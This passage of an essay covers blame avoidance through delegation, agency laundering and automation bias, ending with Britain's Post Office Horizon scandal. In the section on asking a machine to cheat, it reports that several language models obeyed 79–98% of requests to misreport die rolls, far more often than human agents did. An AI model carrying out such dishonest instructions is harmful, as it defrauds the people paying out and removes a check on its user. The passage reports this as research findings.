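When the receivers could not punish, 17% of first players delegated, compared with 56% when they could. Each condition had only about 35 first players, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Other students, who played the game for ten rounds, delegated 53% of the time in the first five and 66% in the last five. The receivers in those games did not punish delegators more harshly as they gained experience.

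The die was a computer program that chose the unequal split 40% of the time, as often as the human deputies had. Delegating to it protected the first player less than delegating to a person did, but he still lost fewer than the 4.64 points he would have lost in that version by choosing the unequal split himself. Perhaps the receivers gave him some credit for taking a chance on the fair result.

### How much blame a delegator keeps

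Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a way to calculate each player's share of responsibility for an unequal split. Before anyone moves, an observer can estimate the probability of that split from how people usually play. Each player is responsible in proportion to how much his or her move raised that probability. Moves by chance don't count, and nobody is responsible if the split doesn't happen.

For the version in which the first player could only choose the equal split or delegate, a separate group of students guessed, on average, that 62% of first players would delegate and that 39% of deputies would then choose the unequal split.

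| Stage | Probability of the unequal split | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 0.62 × 0.39 = 0.24 | |
| After the first player delegates | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| After the deputy chooses it | 1 | 0.61 |

The total rise is 0.76, so the first player bears 0.15 ÷ 0.76, or about 20%, of the responsibility, and the deputy bears about 80%.

Across the different versions, this measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the outcome and 29% for one based on how unkind each player's move was.

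Even so, the receivers punished delegators more than the measure predicts. In the version just described, 35% of the points they took from the two players came from the first player, rather than the predicted 20%. In the main version, the measure assigns a delegator only 2% of the responsibility, but delegators received 25% of the punishment. The 2% is low because people expected deputies to be about as fair as first players, so delegating barely changed the chance of an unequal split.

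That seems to be the wrong comparison for judging moral responsibility. A manager who hands claims to a careless analyst can't excuse himself by pointing out that most managers are just as careless. What he could have done instead matters more, and the first player could have guaranteed the equal split. The receivers seem to have given this some weight, though much less than the counterfactual test would.

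### Agents who have little choice

Using an intermediary can reduce punishment even when the intermediary, unlike the deputy in the Zurich game, has no chance to be fair. In an experiment by Lucas Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, a player could take money from an intermediary who was supposed to share $10 with a recipient. If the player took all $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share. An observer could punish only the player, yet punished him less than if he had kept the $10 himself without an intermediary.

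In a later variation on the Zurich game, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. First players who used him still lost fewer points and earned more than those who chose an unfair split directly. The receivers also punished the intermediary more than when he had no part in the decision. He escaped this extra punishment only when all he did was start a random draw between the two splits. Apparently people can be blamed for making a choice even when none of their options is fair. If the manager at the benefits office let a caseworker decide only whether a payment should stop on Monday or on Friday, some claimants would probably blame the caseworker for stopping it.

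People also vary in how they assign blame along a chain of decisions. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, had five people vote in turn between a fairer and a less fair way to divide money with five receivers, with the majority deciding. On average, the receivers punished people who voted for the less fair division, especially if the result was still open when they voted. They gave the most punishment to the third person to vote for it, whose vote decided the result. The first person to vote for it got no extra punishment. Some receivers ignored the order and punished everyone who had voted that way, and others hardly punished anyone.

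The voters partly anticipated that blame would fall on whoever cast the deciding vote, and some avoided casting it for an unkind result. This pattern of blame is convenient for people who start a process, such as the manager, whose rule came long before the caseworker's click settled the cleaner's case.

Delegation can change the outcome of a decision as well as who is blamed for it. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, found that recipients got significantly less money, and often close to nothing, when people hired agents to decide how much to share. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

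Ezquerra and Kujal's *Deciding to Delegate* reports what looks like the opposite result. When people were free to delegate, nearly half kept the decision, and those people gave away less than agents did. Both findings can be right. The people who kept the decision in Ezquerra and Kujal's game may have been the ones who did not mind being selfish in person. Hamman and colleagues' players made the choice repeatedly, so an agent who hoped for more work had a reason to be stingy on their behalf.

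### Avoiding blame and disliking responsibility

Fear of punishment cannot explain every decision to delegate. In the Zurich game without punishment, the 17% who delegated could have earned more on average by choosing the unequal split themselves, because some deputies chose the equal one. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these delegators may have wanted a chance at the larger payoff without seeing themselves as greedy.

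Some people may dislike deciding for others even when they have nothing to be ashamed of. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, tested this with a task that had a right answer and no conflict of interest. Volunteers judged which of two circles contained more dots and then reported how confident they were. Sometimes a correct answer earned points only for them, and sometimes it earned the same number for each of four people in their group.

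Participants were as accurate when the group's points depended on them as when they played only for themselves, but they were less confident. The same was true of 108 volunteers who learned after every trial whether they had been right and saw a summary of their scores every ten trials. People playing only for themselves were just as confident when a correct answer was worth four times as much, so larger stakes do not explain the difference.

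In another version, the volunteers could leave the answer to a panel of experts. They did so more often when deciding for the group than for themselves if the experts were right 90% of the time, but not if the experts were right 70% of the time.

Lower confidence can explain this pattern. Suppose a woman is 92% sure of her answer when it affects only her and 88% sure when it affects the group. If she goes with whichever judgment she trusts more, she will keep the first decision and delegate the second to experts who are right 90% of the time. She will keep both if the experts are right only 70% of the time. Bao and colleagues' model works roughly like this, with an added preference for or against delegating. In their simulations, the drop in confidence was enough to produce the extra delegation to the better experts.

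The group could not punish a wrong answer in this procedure, so it is hard to attribute the result to blame avoidance, although some volunteers may have imagined the others' disappointment. Counting dots is also very different from stopping someone's income. But the experiment suggests a more sympathetic explanation for a caseworker who always follows the analyst. She may defer because she worries about getting a claimant's case wrong, rather than because she wants someone else to blame. If so, threatening her with blame could make her defer even more.

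The person who receives a decision may not want it either. In an experiment with 130 people, *Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2013) found that those who might be handed a decision did not favour delegation and considered the decision rather a burden. An office could easily pass an unwelcome choice down until it reached somebody who could not delegate it.

### Politicians and consultants

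Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to hand out favours themselves. In 1982 the political scientist Morris Fiorina made a similar argument about legislators, who can avoid, or at least disguise, their responsibility for the results of regulation by giving an agency a broad mandate and letting it work out the details. Roland Vaubel made a similar claim about the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. A government that wants to cut spending but fears the voters can say that the Fund insisted.

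In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood describes three broad strategies officials use to avoid blame. They can delegate the decision, argue about how bad the result was and whose fault it was, or choose policies and routines that are easy to defend, such as a fixed protocol.

It is hard to show how often officials delegate to avoid blame, because legislatures also delegate when their members know little about a subject, such as drug safety or aircraft engines. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed such reasons from their game, so their results show that blame avoidance can be enough to make people delegate, but not how often it is the main reason in government. The receivers in the game also knew exactly who had chosen what, which voters usually don't. Voters' ignorance might help a politician avoid blame, or it might lead voters to blame whoever is most visible, including the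 minister.

The evidence about consultants has the same weakness. Companies in financial trouble sometimes hire a temporary executive to carry out a restructuring. The McShane Group, which supplied these executives, advertised that they could make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leaders would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Bartling and Fischbacher quote the advertisement and suggest that companies may hire management consultants partly for the same reason, although consultants only give advice.

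An advertisement is good evidence that the seller thought customers wanted cover from blame, but it does not show how many did or whether employees were fooled. Most clients probably want both expertise and cover, and the two are hard to separate because a respected consultant provides more of each. A client who had decided to cut jobs before asking for advice would be a clearer case of seeking cover.

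### Asking a machine to cheat

A person who delegates to a machine can choose how explicit to make the instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that this choice greatly affects how honest people are. They asked people in the United States to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each spot they reported. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple computer program.

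| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person had to tell the program to report, for example, a two as a six, whereas a person using the dial only had to ask for more profit, and the program selected which numbers to change.

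Part of the difference may come from how Köbis and colleagues classified people. They counted anyone who moved the dial away from accuracy at all as at least a partial cheater, and someone who set it near the middle may have thought that was reasonable. But the main results held when they looked at the size of the reported rolls instead. The more likely explanation is that vague instructions made it easier for people to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Avoiding other people's blame is unlikely to be the main one, since the experiment had no punishment.

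The minister's savings target worked rather like the dial, although nobody at the benefits office was trying to cheat. The minister would surely have refused to sign an order to stop honest people's income, but the target let her ask for savings without finding out what they would involve.

Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions were requests to cheat, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans.

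The agents differed far more in what they did with the instructions. Across the two experiments, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. In the die experiment, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. The models complied less often in the tax experiment, about 60% of the time overall. The best remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each person's instructions. All four models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

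A human deputy can act as a check as well as someone to blame. In the Zurich game, 60% of deputies chose the equal split even though it cost them money. A person who delegates to an obedient machine loses that check on their own bad instructions.

### Whether others excuse people who use machines

Someone who uses a machine to decide may feel less guilty, but other people may not see them as less guilty. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-person games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. People who could delegate did so 38% of the time when their partner would know and 41% when their partner would not.

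That 3-percentage-point difference is much smaller than the 39 points that punishment added in Zurich, but the experiments tested different things. The Zurich players were tempted to be selfish and wanted to avoid a fine. Dvorak and colleagues' games had no separate punishment stage, and letting ChatGPT decide was not obviously selfish. Secrecy was useful mainly because partners treated players worse when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. For example, 74% trusted a human partner with money, but only 62% did when ChatGPT would make the partner's decision.

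One of the games, the ultimatum game, comes closer to punishment. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People demanded slightly more to accept an offer from ChatGPT than one from a human (4.17 on average, compared with 4.12). The person behind ChatGPT lost money when an offer was rejected, so delegating the offer gave that person no protection.

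This fits the results with the die. When the Zurich players delegated to a person, the receivers had somebody else to punish. A die or a chatbot has no money to lose, so anger about the result can fall only on the person who used it or on nobody. That may be why people who delegated to the die lost more than twice as many points as those who used a human deputy. A die is only a rough substitute for an algorithm, though, because nobody thinks a die considers the case.

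In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left nearly all of its roughly 1,300 resident physicians off its first COVID-19 vaccine list, and its leaders blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide the responsibility for incidents like this one. On average, they gave about 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI.

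People who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. The shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to be taken from others. Joo removed this limit in later experiments and found that seeing a mind in the AI did increase the blame people put on it. In some of these experiments, the AI had a name, an age and hobbies. But participants could not separately blame a manager who buys a system and relies on it, so the study provides little evidence about whether such a manager would escape blame.

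Users may excuse themselves more readily than others would excuse them. In a game where people could involve ChatGPT in dividing $10 with someone else, many thought ChatGPT could take on moral responsibility. Those people delegated to it, acted more selfishly and felt less moral discomfort.

### Agency laundering and honest delegation

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare some uses of automated systems to money laundering. A criminal mixes illegal cash with a shop's ordinary takings so that nobody asks where it came from. Similarly, a person can mix her own decision with the workings of a committee or an algorithm so that nobody asks for her reasons. On their definition, she launders her agency over some matter if:

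1. She is morally responsible for it.
2. She gives some other person, group or process a part in causing what happens.
3. She suggests that this other party has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far she caused the result herself.
5. She therefore fails to give an adequate account of what happened.

A simple example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and could do it herself, but does not want to face the people who teach it. She appoints a committee of colleagues who she knows will vote against the subject, and when the teachers complain, she says the committee decided. In a second version, the chair has the same goal and expects the same vote, but she appoints the committee because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically.

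Only the first chair launders her agency. Both chairs owe their colleagues an explanation for setting up the committee, and the second can explain herself fully by giving her real reason. To do the same, the first would have to admit that she chose the members to get the result she wanted.

An administrator can do the same with a statistical system. Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS, which rates teachers by their pupils' test results, to help decide whom to fire. The district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But progress also depends on many things besides the teacher, and the American Statistical Association has pointed out that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. Rubel and colleagues argue that the district therefore gave the teachers it fired a faulty explanation.

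Rubel and colleagues contrast this with a Wisconsin case in which a judge sentencing Eric Loomis referred to his risk of reoffending, as scored by a program called COMPAS. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons for it. It prohibited courts from using such scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. The judge therefore had to answer for the sentence himself. They admit that a judge in this position might take his conclusion from the score and then invent other reasons for it, which would hide the program's influence.

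A company can also launder its agency by claiming a responsibility gap. If it sells a toy robot without testing it properly and the robot injures a child, the company may say that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. That may be true of this accident, but the company still has to explain why it didn't test the toy properly before selling it. A company can also shift blame onto a person, for instance by giving an employee too little time to correct a system and then blaming her. Madeleine Elish calls this arrangement a moral crumple zone.

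The definition is hard to apply because the two chairs do the same thing in public and differ only in their motives. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder her agency without intending to. People who delegate openly may still escape blame. Delegators in the Zurich experiment avoided most of the punishment even though nobody hid anything from the receivers.

Outsiders can look for signs of the motive, such as who chose the committee and whether its members could realistically have disagreed. They can also watch how a delegator treats an unwelcome answer. The Australian department that ran Robodebt never took delivery of a consultancy's critical report, which suggests it was unwilling to let outside experts settle the matter. The manager at the benefits office could make his motive easier to check by announcing, before he uses the model, how many wrongful stops would make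 him switch it off.

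## Why people stop checking automated systems

The manager at the benefits office can only count the wrongful stops found by the caseworker who confirms each score. If she confirms whatever the model produces, the count will stay near zero and the model will look excellent. Relying on the model in this way is automation bias, which can also mean assuming that nothing is wrong when a system gives no warning.

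### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output when other information contradicts it. The caseworker makes one if she confirms the cleaner's stop despite the payslips in the file. A person makes an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. The caseworker makes one if she passes over a letter reporting the claimant's new job because the claim scored 30.

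In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, a person does not look at contrary evidence that she could easily have consulted. In the strong form, which they treat as deference, she has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

Both forms of automation bias require that the person could have obtained contrary evidence. If the caseworker had no way of getting the payslips, confirming the stop would be a mistake but not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload, so an error by a caseworker with forty claims to clear before lunch may not count as automation bias.

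The strong form of this bias is harder to identify than it sounds. A caseworker who disagrees with an analyst or a machine that is right 95% of the time should usually accept the answer she is given, even though she will sometimes accept a wrong answer that she was right to doubt. She is biased only if she trusts the source more than its reliability warrants, and a single mistake can't show that.

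Early researchers studied pilots. In a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. With an automated checklist, 75% followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. A 1998 study found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

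### Experiments with AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
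|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and few hospitals would keep using one that was wrong 30% of the time. The study measures how far radiologists will follow advice they believe comes from a machine, not how often they make mistakes at work.

Later experiments used real chatbots. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people worked alone, and others could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly told GPT-4o to give the tempting answer confidently on a random selection of the puzzles. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

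That figure slightly overstates the harm, because people who ask for help with a puzzle may have been unable to solve it anyway. A fairer comparison includes everyone, whether or not they asked. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. People given the inaccurate chatbot therefore had roughly 30% fewer correct answers than people working alone. Shaw and Nave also found that people with the chatbot were more confident than people without it (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half its answers were wrong.

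Training professionals to use AI critically does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

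After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the faulty ones by about 28 points on average. But every doctor in the trial worked with AI, so the results can't show whether doctors with a sometimes faulty chatbot do worse than doctors without one.

The task most like the caseworker's is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and put in four kinds of error. People caught 82% of the misspelt numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the rules for what counted as a company's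 emissions.

The cleaner's wage records were accurate, and a caseworker could spot the error in the score only if she understood how four-weekly pay works.

### People who do not over-rely on machines

Other studies find much less automation bias, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

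Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave in to wrong AI advice fairly rarely. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, the advice changed their judgment of whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold. In 38 of those cases (about 7% of all assessments) they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake. Time pressure did not make them give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger.

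In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials in which they could have checked it, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

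The researchers suspect that the cadets' training explains this, but the cadets may simply have been better at the task. In the practice rounds they got 77% right, whereas the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The public also did the experiment in 2022, three years before the cadets. A more telling result is that the cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a machine.

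Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow a machine more than a person. They gave members of the public a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source made no clear difference to this effect.

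A caseworker who ignores the score for most claimants might still accept it for the ones she already distrusts, and her overall rate of agreement with the model would not reveal this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third study, with civil servants, found neither this selective pattern nor automation bias. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and they suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful.

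People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In that case, Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

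The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general human tendency to defer to machines. Most experiments that found large effects also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have followed a confident colleague just as readily.

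### How a better machine can leave more mistakes

Much of this behaviour makes sense if checking takes effort. Suppose it costs a caseworker 1 unit of effort to check a case properly, a caught error is worth 50 to her, and checking catches 80% of errors. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, checking one case brings her on average:

0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2

That is more than it costs, so she checks. She misses a fifth of the errors, so 1% of cases stay wrong.

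The office then buys a better model that is wrong in only 1% of cases. Checking now brings her 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4, which is less than it costs, so she stops. The final error rate is still 1%, so claimants are no better off even though the new model makes a fifth as many errors as the old one.

She stops checking when the error rate falls below 1 ÷ (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. An improvement that only just crosses this line does harm:

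| Machine's error rate | Average gain from checking a case | Does she check? | Cases still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | Yes | 2% |
| 5% | 2.0 | Yes | 1% |
| 3% | 1.2 | Yes | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.8 | No | 2% |
| 1% | 0.4 | No | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | No | 0.5% |

In the model, an office that cut its error rate from 5% to 2% would double the number of mistakes that reached claimants. Some evidence from outside the model supports this pattern. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

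The caseworker has an understandable reason to stop checking, since at a 1% error rate she would catch less than one mistake, on average, for every hundred claims she checked. But the 50 is only what a caught error is worth to her, and it may be worth far more to the claimant. If a wrongful stop did 500 units of harm, checking would still be worthwhile at that rate (0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4). The office could give her more reason to check by making checks quicker or by giving her more credit for the errors she finds.

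She also decides whether to check based on what she believes the error rate is, and once she stops checking, she can't update that belief. Suppose the model gets 1% of claims wrong overall, but 30% of claims from people paid every four weeks. Checking one of those claims would bring her 12 at a cost of 1, so she would check them if somebody told her which ones they were.

Doctors seem to benefit from information about how reliable an AI's recommendations are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher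 than the other doctors. The trial tested both aids together, so the benefit may have come from either. Doctors may also stop checking cases marked green, and the three models might miss the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

Another solution is to plant errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the office adds mistakes to another 2%, then 3% of the cases the caseworker reviews contain errors. If she gets the same credit for catching either kind, she goes back to checking everything, which takes more of her time but leaves only 0.2% of real cases wrong.

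Beck and colleagues found partial support for the effort model. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A cash bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, which does not fit the model. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, and no bonus would help people catch errors they don't know how to recognise.

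In Shaw and Nave's third study, people earned a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they rejected that answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback, but they still followed most of the wrong answers.

### Staff measured by agreement with an algorithm

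An employer can also discourage checking by punishing people who disagree with the system's output. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns nH Predict, a program used by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. The program estimates how long an elderly patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with others in a large database.

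In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT that managers had given staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the program's prediction, and later within 1%. Their report drew on internal documents and former employees, who said staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. The same month, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

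UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what it will pay for. It says the program is a guide that helps staff plan a patient's care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a case, so he did not decide whether the program had replaced doctors' judgment or whether staff had followed it against their own.

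The complaint's most quoted figure is an alleged error rate of over 90% for nH Predict, based on how often patients win when they appeal against a refusal. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, which is very little evidence about the other 99,800. Patients probably appeal when their case is strong, but many who are old and ill may put up with a wrongful refusal.

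If the reported targets were real, the effort model suggests they would discourage checking. Suppose a caseworker's manager is displeased each time she overrules the program, which lowers the value to her of catching an error by 45, to just 5. She will then check only if the program is wrong more than 25% of the time (1 ÷ (0.8 × 5)). The manager will see that staff almost always agree with the program, and could easily take this as proof that it works.

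### Feeling responsible for a machine's decision

Caseworkers might also check less because they feel less responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* claims that AI weakens people's sense of responsibility for decisions they make with its help, but its evidence is more complicated. In one of its studies, on self-driving cars, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Yet they said they accepted responsibility for what happened, and their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control.

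A driver can sincerely accept responsibility and still not watch the road. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a hiring experiment that suggests the same. People checked more when they were warned that the system made errors, but not when they were told they were responsible.

There is better evidence about how responsible a person looks to others. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 people each read one of three versions of a legal decision that went wrong because somebody had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility and the AI's on scales from 1 to 7.

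| What the AI did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Readers blamed the reviewer less when the machine did more, but those versions also gave the reviewer less authority and fewer chances to step in, as Liu and Li acknowledge. Someone whose job is to look for procedural errors has less control than someone who weighs the evidence herself, so readers may have been applying the ordinary rule that people with less control deserve less blame. To find out whether AI lowers responsibility by itself, a study would have to keep the reviewer's powers the same and change only the machine's part.

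Between the first version and the last, participants' rating of the human fell by 1.69 while their rating of the AI rose by 2.77, so the two ratings don't add up to a fixed total. Because the participants judged a fictional reviewer, their answers don't show how responsible real reviewers feel.

### The Post Office and Horizon

One of the gravest known cases of people trusting a computer over the evidence in front of them involved accounting software, not AI. From 1999, Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches, most of them self-employed, counted the cash, and Horizon calculated how much there should have been. If the cash was short, the Post Office made the subpostmasters pay the difference.

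Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Jo Hamilton, who had a village shop and post office in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for dealing with a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled. Subpostmasters had to confirm that their books balanced before they could begin a new trading period, so some signed figures they knew were false. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, although its own investigator had found no evidence that she had stolen anything.

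Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 a High Court judge ruled that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He could not, and the costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. In 2010 Seema Misra was sent to prison while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had given evidence in support of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system.

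The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, later put the number of people convicted across the United Kingdom at about 1,000.

Many people trusted Horizon partly because it usually worked. But a system can be right about nearly every branch and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that among 10,000 branches in a year, the software wrongly reports a large shortfall in 50, and theft by the subpostmaster causes one in another 50. Horizon is right about 99.5% of branches, yet half the people with large shortfalls are innocent. Investigators dealt only with people who had shortfalls, but judged them by the system's reliability across all branches.

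The trust was also circular. Investigators relied on the accounts, the lawyers relied on the investigators and on Fujitsu, and the courts relied on the lawyers to disclose anything that cast doubt on the case. The Post Office then treated its convictions as evidence that Horizon was sound. In 2012 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, told members of parliament that the Post Office had won every prosecution involving Horizon, which was untrue. The subpostmasters had evidence to the contrary, but it was scattered across hundreds of branches, and each of them thought they were the only one having problems.

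Automation bias describes the early years reasonably well, but the later years less so. In 2010 an internal report advised against an independent review of Horizon, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and might have to halt its prosecutions. If the Post Office avoided a review because of what it might find, it had already begun to doubt the system. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that Jenkins had known about bugs and failed to mention them in evidence. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but the people it had already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020. For years it also wrongly denied that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

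A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office had settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024, after a television drama caused a public outcry, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

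The inquiry published its first volume in July 2025. Williams found that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce errors, while the organisation kept up the pretence that its figures were always accurate. He thought that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The volume covered the harm to the victims and the compensation schemes, which he criticised as slow and needlessly adversarial, and deferred the question of who was to blame. By June 2025 the government had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,300 claimants, and the police had identified seven suspects but charged nobody. Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation.

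### The presumption that computers work

English law had made Horizon's figures unusually hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule because it thought most computer errors were either easy to notice or came from people entering the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

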